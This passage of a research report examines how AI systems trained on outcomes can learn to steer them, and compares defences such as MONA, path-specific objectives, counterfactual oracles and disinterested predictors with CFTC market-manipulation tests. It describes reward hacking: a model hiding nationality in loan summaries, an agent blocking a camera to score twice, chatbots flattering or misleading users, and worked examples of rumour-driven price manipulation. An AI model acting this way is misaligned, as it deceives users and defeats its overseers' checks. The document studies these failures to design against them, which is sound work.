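The table only partly supports that explanation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer falsehoods. In most cases, false or misleading content also increased far too little to account for the gain directly. Llama's win rate in sales, for example, rose by 5.9 points, while its misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Training clearly rewarded the models for winning over their audience, but these figures don't establish that they did so by using falsehoods.

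El and Zou then showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The persuasion the model learned from simulated buyers therefore also worked on real people, at least when they stated a preference without spending money.

Meta tested a trained chatbot on users of Meta AI, who can react to a response with a heart and do so for about one response in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million past responses to predict which responses would receive a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a moderate or high weight.

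Meta randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline version trained without the hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the high-weight version received 28% more, or about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score, which came from another trained model, fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the high-weight one.

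The high-weight version also said goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some users who typed gibberish received repeated goodbyes. In the past data, responses with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, mostly because people often give hearts when a conversation is ending. Training increased the use of "bye" as if the word itself caused the hearts.

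Farewells would account for only about 7% of the increase even if each additional "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart. The change in tone probably mattered more.

Because Meta assigned the versions at random, this experiment provides the best evidence of any here that training on people's reactions changes the reactions of real people. It supports all three claims for hearts. It doesn't show the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. A more cheerful chatbot may be partly what users wanted, but the fall in helpfulness suggests that hearts are an imperfect guide to what is good for them.

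All the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model could find more ways to influence people, but it might also be better at recognizing what its developers would object to. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often current systems steer outcomes.

### Forecasters trained on settled questions

Many developers now train language models to forecast real events, and most of this training gives the model no reason to steer those events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. Its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of much larger models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets returned more than 10%.

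The training rewarded the model for a low quadratic loss on questions whose answers were already known. For example, if the question is whether a parliament passed a bill last March, and it did, the training software stores the answer as 1 before the model makes its forecast, so the forecast cannot change it. Even a forecast that would have caused a panic if published is scored against what happened without it.

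If a model's forecast can't influence the event it is scored on, the model can improve its score only by predicting better, as long as it can't tamper with the stored answer or the scoring software.

A model trained on old data may still be able to influence the outcome it is scored on. Meta's hearts came from past conversations, but the training scored each new response by the hearts it was likely to attract, so the chatbot could raise its reward by changing what it said. A forecaster trained on settled questions, by contrast, cannot affect the outcomes that determine its score.

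A forecasting model might also be rewarded for looking up an outcome instead of steering it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions to train a model that searches the web before forecasting. If the model had found a news report of the result, it would have received a high reward without having to forecast. The researchers therefore excluded anything published after each question's cutoff date from its searches. Such a leak spoils the test of forecasting skill, but it doesn't teach the model to influence outcomes.

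After training, the model made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8, and its stated probabilities became 30–40% better calibrated. It scored slightly better than four leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Opus, where lower is better.

Neither project tested for steering, so they provide no evidence about whether these models can or do steer outcomes. They do show that developers can train a useful forecaster on real outcomes without rewarding steering. However, this protection covers only the training. If a bank later publishes the model's forecasts, they can affect events like any other forecast, although the training never rewarded that effect.

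### Live events and trading profits

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. The system researches each question, makes a forecast, and receives its reward after the event is over. This prevents leaks, since the system can't look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. But the outcome is still undecided when the system acts, so its reward could depend on its influence over that outcome.

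Whether an AI system can influence the events it is rewarded for forecasting depends on what it can do and who sees its forecasts. A system that can only read web pages and submit a private forecast has practically no influence over an election or a storm. If it can also publish posts or send emails, or if investors follow its forecasts, it may be able to influence the event and therefore its reward. The developer then has to rely on restricting the system's actions, whereas on questions that are already settled, the system can't change the outcome.

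Some training on live questions does not reward the outcome. *FutureWorld* mentions a system from the company UniPat AI that is scored on its forecasting process instead, using a rubric.

Training an agent on its trading profits gives it even more opportunities to influence its reward. An agent could buy 1,000 contracts at 40 cents, spread a rumour that raises the price to 55 cents, and sell them for a profit of $150, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster scored with a quadratic loss would gain nothing from the higher price.

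A simulated market can remove these opportunities. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests trading agents by replaying old orders and trades from Kalshi contracts on cryptocurrency, weather and sports. The results are already fixed, and the recorded traders can't react to a rumour. In the first tests, agents that traded carelessly lost money to fees and bad bets. Skill on such a test is weak evidence of what an agent would do in a live market, where it could also affect other people.

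Krueger and colleagues' experiment suggests a less obvious risk, which is that a company could select for steering without writing it into a reward. The company might train its trading agents only on settled questions, then run 20 slightly different versions in a live market and keep copying the most profitable ones, a procedure very similar to population-based training. If one version happened to post comments that moved prices or events in its favour, the company would be selecting for that behaviour. No published experiment appears to have tested this with trading agents.

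### AI agents in prediction markets

AI agents already trade event contracts with real money. In February 2026, the software company Olas launched Polystrat, an agent that trades on prediction markets (Castro, 2026, *AI Agents Take The Reins Of Prediction Markets*). In September, the investing app Public announced that its customers could use AI agents to trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

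Customers traded about $142 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*), but there seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of that came from AI agents.

An agent's ability to steer outcomes depends more on its tools than on how much it trades. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a live comparison of AI models as traders, agents on Kalshi can buy contracts and search the web. On Polymarket, they can also search the whole exchange for opportunities. These tools give an agent little power over most events, although large trades can move a price. A general-purpose agent that also has access to its owner's email and social media accounts could contact the people involved in an event or publish a false report about it.

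Such an agent would be more dangerous if it could choose its market. It couldn't do much to sway a presidential election, but it might find a contract on a minor local decision that a few persuasive emails could change.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI trading agent trying to change an event it had bet on. The nearest example is Terminator2, a Manifold account whose posts describe it as an autonomous AI agent. It created a market on whether any AI agent would earn a return of more than 10% on prediction markets by the end of 2026. It disclosed that it was one of the agents in question, with 12 positions, and that it would resolve the market itself. It therefore has an interest in the outcome of a market whose resolution it controls, but there is no sign that it has misused that control.

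AI-written text is already spreading around prediction markets. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* describes how low-quality websites can use uncertain events to attract readers. If a market gives a chief executive a 40% chance of leaving, a website can publish articles that treat the resignation as certain. Such articles could mislead traders and might even put pressure on the company. Alethea's account concerns content farms rather than trading agents. An agent with publishing tools could do the same, but the account is no evidence that one has.

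The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that trading agents don't steer the outcomes they bet on. To detect steering, someone would have to match an agent's messages with its positions and check whether it would have sent the same messages without the bet. An exchange can see the agent's trades but usually not its emails or posts, while the agent's owner can see both but has little reason to report profitable steering. The rules are also unsettled, and the CFTC scheduled a panel for October 28, 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for people, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

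## Which designs stop an AI agent from being rewarded for steering?

A developer can try to prevent steering by choosing a training reward that steering doesn't raise. For a forecaster, the developer can use questions that are already settled. That doesn't work for the notification system, because its job is to affect what users do.

An alert can increase the system's reward by offering a story worth reading, raising a false alarm, changing what the user will click on next month, or corrupting the log. Researchers have proposed several designs that remove some of these ways to increase the reward but leave others.

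### Scoring alerts as if users' interests hadn't changed

Suppose the notification system runs for two months. As before, 200 of its 1,000 users follow football, and matching alerts to interests gets clicks from 16% of users. Sending everyone football alerts in the first month gets clicks from only 12%, but suppose it also turns another 300 users into football followers. With 500 followers, matched alerts get clicks from 25% of users in the second month. The two monthly click rates then add up to 37 points, compared with 32 if the system had matched alerts to interests in both months, so ordinary training would reward the system for changing people's interests.

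Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose calculating the reward as if the agent's action had left the protected variable alone:

reward for action a = U(a, Z(ā))

U is the usual reward, Z is the variable the agent shouldn't use, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have had under some default action ā. If users' interests would have stayed the same by default, the second month can now contribute at most 16 points, however many users the system has converted. Converting users earns at most 28 points in total, while matching alerts to their existing interests earns 32.

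This cuts the path from alerts through interests to later clicks, but the system can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If a World Cup turns 300 people into football fans, the system can then send them football alerts, because each new decision starts from users' actual interests.

The developer has to estimate what Z would have been. They could simulate how interests would develop under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how interests usually drift, or assume interests stay at their current value.

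Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's interests fit, since no developer can say how much somebody ought to like football. An asset's price can fit too, because deliberately moving it may be illegal. If the developer scored the trading agent from the earlier example as if its rumour hadn't moved the price, the agent would gain nothing from the rumour. But scoring the agent as if the price had stayed fixed would also remove the profit from correctly predicting a rise, so the developer would need to estimate how the price would have moved without the agent.

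In a small simulation of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the person's position is protected, the agent takes the long path, because the short path is scored as if the person were still there and so earns nothing. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

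The researchers also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, protecting users' interests but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests somewhat.

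Protecting the user's interests does not remove the reward for tonight's false alarm, which works by creating a false belief about what the alert contains. If the developer also protected the user's beliefs about an alert's contents, and scored the agent as if they hadn't changed, it would earn nothing for false or truthful alerts, because both work through those beliefs.

### Rewarding one step at a time

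Instead of protecting particular variables, a developer can stop counting later rewards altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with a judgement from an overseer, who may be a person or another model:

score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For the notification system, the immediate reward could be tonight's click, and an editor could estimate whether the alert will serve the user well in the long run. Next month's clicks don't count toward the score for tonight's alert, so the system is rewarded for converting people to football only if the editor approves.

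The researchers used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent can have one on all of them. The diagram still has a path from the MONA agent's action to the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

They tested MONA on three tasks:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad code easy to pass off as good. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests it hadn't seen.
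- **Judging loans.** The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
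- **Pushing boxes.** In Camera Dropbox, a simulated agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

In the two language-model tasks, both methods gave the same reward for each step and differed only in how training used those rewards, so MONA didn't need an overseer who could recognise the cheating.

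Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the data that the MONA team released for a neural network version of the box task. Heath also replaced the exact approval scores with scores from simple learned models:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
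| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might bring back the useful behaviour, the cheating or both.

MONA can make an agent perform worse, even with a good overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who doesn't see the point of such a move won't approve it, so a MONA agent would probably never learn it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually still detect and fix. They meant it for later systems whose plans people can't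 evaluate.

The overseer could learn more by waiting to see how each plan turns out, but then the outcome would again affect the agent's reward, which MONA is meant to prevent. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model in training soon learned to hide nationality in the summaries again, because this helped the fixed copy score well.

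The overseer could also consult a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid up the price without mentioning the cheating. The overseer would then reward the cheating without knowing about it. An accurate forecast of success is a poor basis for approval when the agent can succeed in ways the overseer wouldn't want.

MONA also can't stop cheating that takes only one step. For example, a model can write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, or a notification system can send a false emergency alert. Shorter steps may be easier to oversee, but a single alert can hardly be shortened.

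### When the agent learns what to maximise

So far the developer has decided what to reward. Some agents instead learn what to reward by asking people as they work, so they can also steer the answers. Suppose the notification system asks each user whether to judge its alerts by clicks or by a weekly rating. If clicks are easier to get, the system gains by asking when the user is likely to choose clicks.

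Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that rule out some of this behaviour. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with:

E[R | do(π)] = E[R | do(π′)] for every pair of policies π and π′

R is the reward function the agent eventually learns, and the condition must hold from every point in the process, not just the start. A process is uninfluenceable if R depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change:

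P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of everything the agent has done and seen. The agent can infer from h which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the reward function.

In the main example, a child asks one of two parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer decides the career. Banking is worth 10 to a child who has learned to value it, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who has learned to value that instead.

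| What the parents would say | Can the child steer the answer? | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | In some cases, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Yes | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her even if there were a 1-point penalty for doing so under either reward function, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point from asking the father.

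In the middle case, the choice of parent decides the career if the parents disagree. But the child doesn't know which parent would say what, so the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever one the child chooses.

An agent can still benefit from this kind of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is 50% whatever it chooses, so its maximum causal effect on that outcome is zero. But if it switches, it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. The program can profit from this influence, unlike the official with the hidden switch earlier, because the coin also decides which side it plays.

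Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, and therefore the same best behaviour. Some uninfluenceable process must then also reward the chess program for switching and losing, which weakens the case for relying on uninfluenceability alone. The facts that determine the reward have to be the right ones as well as outside the agent's control.

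The researchers propose using the answer the agent would have received under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write on a note in an envelope in an hour. It can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

The test used a small simulated world with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one setting, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking them so that it could remain officially undecided, and took the money. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, it scored −0.1. The agent with the remedy went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

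This design stops the agent from influencing which outcome it is rewarded for, but the agent can still use any means available to bring that outcome about. If users freely choose clicks as the goal, the system can still send false alarms to get them. The design also limits the developer's ability to correct mistakes while the agent runs, because Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify during that time to be riggable. Being able to make such corrections is a large part of why a developer would want an agent to learn from people.

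### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody reads can't change the event it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In a few randomly chosen rounds, the answer goes to an automatic scorer and no person ever sees it. In all other rounds, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

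In the earlier bankruptcy example, the company's chance of failing was 30% with no forecast, 20% after "survive" and 90% after "fail". Suppose 1% of answers go unread:

| Answer | Expected reward if every answer is published and scored | Expected reward if only the unread 1% count |
|---|---|---|
| "Survive" | 0.80 | 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 |
| "Fail" | 0.90 | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 |

The oracle now does best by answering "survive", because the panic that "fail" would cause happens only in rounds that don't count toward its reward.

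However, the oracle learns nothing from 99% of its answers. To collect 1,000 scored answers, the developer needs about 100,000 questions, and there is a 37% chance that none of the answers to 100 consecutive questions will be scored. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would restore their average size but wouldn't add any examples. Hiding 10% of the answers would provide ten times as many scored answers, but people would have to do without one answer in ten.

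The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but the predictions people read stayed wrong. For that company, the only forecast that would come true after being read is 10.5, and the oracle's training doesn't reward it for giving that forecast.

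Unread rounds must also be realistic. If people want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to try it even when they can't see the oracle's answer. They mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, or the first will learn to predict a world in which people read the second. Two organisations could cause this problem by accident if each independently hides 1% of its oracle's answers. Both answers would then be hidden in only one round in 10,000, so each oracle would learn almost entirely from a world that the other has influenced.

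*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hidden rounds occur only in the oracle's planning model. Readers would then see every answer, but the forecasts would depend on whether the model correctly describes a world without those answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This may prevent it from sending a long, persuasive message, but its answer can still influence the event. For example, the bankruptcy forecaster can cause a panic with a one-word answer.

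None of this works for the notification system. In the rounds that count, nobody sees the alerts, so nobody can click on them and every alert would get a reward of zero.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a powerful system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues work out how to train such a system. Their central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, which means that the effects of a prediction after its release must not influence which predictor the training produces.

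The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. The developer can't reward its published forecasts for coming true, or choose between versions by how well they perform after release. This would rule out the earlier case of a company that tries 20 trading agents in a live market and copies the most profitable one. The developer may add the results of old forecasts to a later predictor's data, but only as further facts to explain.

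Training on human writing could still teach a system to imitate people who have goals, so the design labels most text as something a person said. The sentence "this company is about to fail" becomes "an analyst wrote that this company is about to fail", and the predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

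For forecasts that affect events, the predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published (the do() notation from earlier). A separate program then picks the forecast by written rules that people can inspect. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, and the program could follow a rule to publish the least harmful one, which is 10%.

If no forecast would match the probability that results from publishing it, the program can publish the one with the smallest error. In the earlier example, officials intervened whenever a forecast exceeded 50%, which cut the event's probability from 80% to 25%. A forecast of 50% would be 30 points too low, while one just above 50% would be about 25 points too high. The program would therefore publish the higher forecast and trigger the intervention. This still steers the event, but people can read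 and change the rule that determines the choice.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million, but these numbers are invented and the proof doesn't supply real ones. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. Both claims are plausible, but the safety of a real system depends on them, and nobody has measured R or C for a predictor of this kind.

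The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that use the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that people could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal and telling it what happened. A safer use is to check another agent's plans. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if they fall within safety limits.

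The notification system could submit its alerts to the same kind of check. But if its training rewarded it for clicks on approved alerts, it would have an incentive to find harmful alerts that the predictor mistakes for safe ones, even though the predictor itself was not rewarded for clicks.

### Missing variables, wrong models and side effects

Path-specific objectives protect only the variables the developer names. If the developer protects users' interests but not their sleep, the system can still earn reward by getting people into the habit of checking their phones at night. MONA doesn't need a list of variables, because it removes credit for everything that happens after the current step. The developer still has to decide where a step ends, and the overseer has to notice any harm within each step. For a counterfactual oracle, the developer must know every way an answer could reach the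 world, including through the automatic scorer.

Choosing what to protect also involves a moral judgement. A health service might want its alerts to change people's interest in exercise, but a news service probably shouldn't try to change their politics.

The causal model may also be wrong in ways that restore the incentive. Suppose a developer adds up the notification system's rewards over a year and calculates each month's reward from users' interests at the start of that month. January's alerts change the interests used to calculate February's reward, so the system can earn more by changing people's interests. To prevent this, the developer has to score the whole future effect of January's alerts using interests that those alerts can't have changed.

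Experiments can't fully check such a calculation. A randomised trial can show how many extra clicks an alert causes over several months, but usually not how many it would have caused if it hadn't affected how the user's interests developed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. A developer can calculate them in a simulation, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

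Side effects remain even when the model is correct. Suppose alerts with betting odds get clicks from 16% of football followers and match reports get clicks from 14%. The odds also lead three in every 100 recipients to start gambling. A developer who protects gambling habits removes any reward for the later clicks of new gamblers. The system still sends the odds because they get more clicks tonight, so those people start gambling even though the system has no incentive to make them do so.

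Armstrong and Gorman raise a related problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. A system that selects posts for clicks may consistently shift users' opinions as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that their method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter many competing influences. But they concede that stability is hard to prove, and their own simulated users didn't have it.

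A developer who cares about gambling therefore has to measure it, for example by sending no betting odds to a random group of users for several months and comparing them with the rest. If the comparison shows harm, the simplest response is to stop sending odds. Subtracting the measured harm from the system's reward would give the system a reason to influence the measurement. If the developer used a survey, the system could raise its reward by distracting gamblers with alerts whenever the survey arrived.

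## Do the causal, legal and incentive tests agree on hard cases?

Three tests can help judge whether it is safe to reward a person or AI system based on an outcome. The causal test measures how much that person or system can change the outcome's probability. The legal test, as the CFTC applies it, is mainly about whether one participant or a small group can decide how a contract settles. The incentive test compares the gain from changing the outcome with the cost. For a trader, this is the earlier profit condition, N × Δp > C + F, where N is the number of contracts held, Δp is the change in probability, C is the cost of acting and F is the expected penalty.

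The tests agree on easy cases. An ordinary trader's contract on rain passes all three, and a politician's contract on their own speech fails all three. The table compares six harder cases, two of which contrast a narrow outcome with a broad one. US rules on event contracts don't cover AI rewards, so the last two rows treat the agent as a trader holding contracts on its own reward.

| Outcome, and who might change it | How far can they change it? | Can one party or a small group decide it? | Would changing it pay? |
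|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at one station; a trader with a heater | A lot, by warming the sensor | Yes for the record, no for the weather | Yes, if the reading is near the threshold |
| Average of 20 stations; the same trader | Very little | No | Rarely |
| A single pitch; the pitcher | Almost completely | Yes | Yes, if the bets are large enough |
| The pitcher's season total; the pitcher | A lot | No, by the CFTC's reasoning | Usually not, but possibly in the last game |
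| A national election; a wealthy donor | A little, if the race is close | No | No, at any realistic stake |
| A product's launch date; an executive | A lot, by delaying it | Yes | Not for the company, but possibly for the executive |
| A share index; an AI agent that trades the shares | Very little on most days | No | Yes, if the reward ignores trading losses |
| User satisfaction; an AI assistant | A lot | Not strictly, since the user gives the rating | Yes |

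The tests agree about the weather contracts as long as they are applied to the recorded measurements as well as the weather itself. Warming one sensor by 3°C raises a 20-station average by only 0.15°C.

The tests disagree about a pitcher's season total. The CFTC's June proposal put contracts on season-long statistics among those least likely to cause concern, but a pitcher has a lot of control over his own statistics. Suppose a contract pays if he strikes out more than 200 batters, and he reaches his last game with exactly 200. "No" contracts might then cost 2 cents each. He could buy 10,000 of them for $200, report a sore shoulder, miss the game and collect $10,000.

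The donor has some influence over the election but almost no financial reason to use it. If spending $50 million raises a candidate's chances by two percentage points, the donor would need 2.5 billion contracts to break even. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) reports that CFTC staff also regard election results as outside any single person's control. A donor who has already decided to give for political reasons could still profit by buying contracts before announcing the gift.

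The answer for the launch date depends on whose costs we count. Suppose a week's delay would cost the company $2 million. An executive buys 50,000 "No" contracts at 20 cents each, then causes the delay and makes $40,000. If the executive owns 0.1% of the company, their share of its loss is only $2,000. If the company had made the same bet, it would have lost far more from the delay than it gained from the contracts.

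The share index looks safe under the legal test. The CFTC's June proposal puts the values of broad stock indexes outside the special rule, although contracts on them must still satisfy Core Principle 3. But a firm might reward an AI agent whenever the index closes higher than it opened. If daily changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1%, pushing the index up by 0.01% would turn a fall into a rise on about 0.4% of days, or roughly one trading day a year.

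A person would seldom find this worthwhile, because they would have to buy shares at an inflated price and probably sell them at a loss. If the firm leaves those losses out of the agent's reward, C is zero and even a tiny amount of influence is worth using to the agent. In its request for comment, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book* (2026), the CFTC asks about manipulating one market to influence another. Here, the agent's reward takes the place of the second market.

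An AI assistant doesn't decide the user's rating, so strictly speaking it lacks determinative capacity. However, Randall's list of the factors that CFTC staff consider for mention markets includes "manipulation by proxy", which means putting pressure on the person whose conduct settles the contract. An assistant that flatters or misleads a user into giving a higher rating does much the same thing.

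### How well do the legal terms match the formal ones?

Determinative capacity is closely related to coalition influence, the chance that everyone outside the coalition leaves the result undecided. Anyone with determinative capacity has an influence of 1. We could extend this legal idea to groups by finding the smallest group that can always decide the outcome, which is one person for a single pitch and six people for a majority vote among 11.

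Five of the 11 voters come very close to determinative capacity but lack it, because the other six could all vote the same way. If those six vote at random, the chance of that is only 2 in 64, so the five can decide the result 97% of the time.

The CFTC also sometimes counts acts instead of people. For the result of a whole game, its June proposal argues that no individual participant can determine settlement. For one player's statistics over a game, it argues that "no single act has determinative capacity", but the same player performs all those acts. Having to misplay repeatedly makes manipulation more costly and easier to detect, which affects C and F rather than the player's influence.

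The phrase "beyond the control of the parties" roughly corresponds to there being no causal path from any party's actions to the outcome. Without such a path, no party controls the outcome, but a path can exist without giving anyone much control. Every voter's ballot has a path to the election result, so treating any path as control would bar every voter from trading on the election. If control means being able to decide the outcome, the clause would allow a speechwriter to trade on a speech.

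A trader who can threaten or bribe a speaker also has a causal path to the speaker's words, as does almost anyone who can contact the speaker. The causal diagram changes whenever a contract changes hands, because the new holder may have different ways to affect the event.

The match with the profit condition is more straightforward. Position limits reduce N, and surveillance raises F. The June proposal counts trading bans, customer identification and surveillance in a contract's favour. These measures can make manipulation unprofitable even when the event remains just as easy to change.

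A separate CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This should help exchanges notice when one person uses several accounts. Randall reports that staff also consider whether the person who controls an outcome has legal, professional or fiduciary duties. The punishment for breaking those duties adds to F, even if the exchange imposes no penalty.

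A position limit doesn't cap the total N, which includes bets by friends and on other exchanges. Surveillance raises F only if the manipulation looks suspicious. PTG (2026), a trading-industry group, supported the CFTC's reasoning partly because attempts to manipulate aggregate outcomes produce "detectable anomalies". But a pitcher who sits out one game, claiming a sore shoulder, might not produce any. The CFTC also has limited staff to investigate. Randall cites a former enforcement director's remark that the division had fewer than 100 people.

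For an AI agent, F may be zero unless its developer includes a penalty in training. The agent's owner pays any fine, which affects the agent only if the owner changes how the agent works. A training penalty discourages only the steering that the developer detects, so training could favour steering that is harder to detect.

### Close results make small influence decisive

Dechert's example contract pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York. Suppose someone can secretly add 0.2 inches to the measurement, and the extra 0.2 inches has a 2% chance of pushing the total over 8 inches. If they hold 1,000 contracts, their expected gain is $20.

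Event contracts can also have payouts that vary with the measurement. If each contract paid 10 cents per inch of snow, adding 0.2 inches would again earn the manipulator $20 on 1,000 contracts. In this example, the threshold concentrates the manipulator's gain in the few cases where the result is close, but doesn't increase the average gain.

That matters because the manipulator can often wait until just before the deadline. If the measurement is 7.9 inches then, adding 0.2 inches gains the full $1,000 under the threshold contract but still only $20 under the variable one. If tampering costs $100, including the risk of punishment, it would never pay under the variable contract, but it would pay under the threshold contract whenever the manipulator could see that the result was close.

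The test should therefore measure the influence someone will have at the last moment they can act, given what they can see by then. An exchange that measures influence only when it lists the contract will often underestimate it. The share-index agent, for example, has a negligible effect over a year but a decisive one on the rare day when the index is almost unchanged just before the close.

A close result doesn't prove that anyone could have exploited it. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In hindsight, a few hundred voters could have changed the outcome, but no donor could have known that before the election.

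Variable payouts would remove many of these sudden jumps. They also fit the law, since the statutory definition quoted by Dechert covers the "extent of an occurrence" as well as whether it happens. But they are less useful to someone who needs a fixed payment if snow closes their business.

Developers can avoid thresholds too. An assistant that earns a bonus only if its average rating for the week reaches 4.5 has an especially strong incentive to flatter users when the average is 4.49 on the last day. Rewarding the average itself would spread that incentive over the week but not remove it.

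### Many copies of one AI model

Tests that consider each trader separately can badly underestimate the influence of AI agents that run on the same model. As calculated earlier, one of 101 voters has an influence of 0.080. If 11 of them vote the same way because they all follow the same AI model's advice, their joint influence is about 0.75.

The copies don't need to communicate. Given similar information and instructions, they may make the same choice because they work in the same way.

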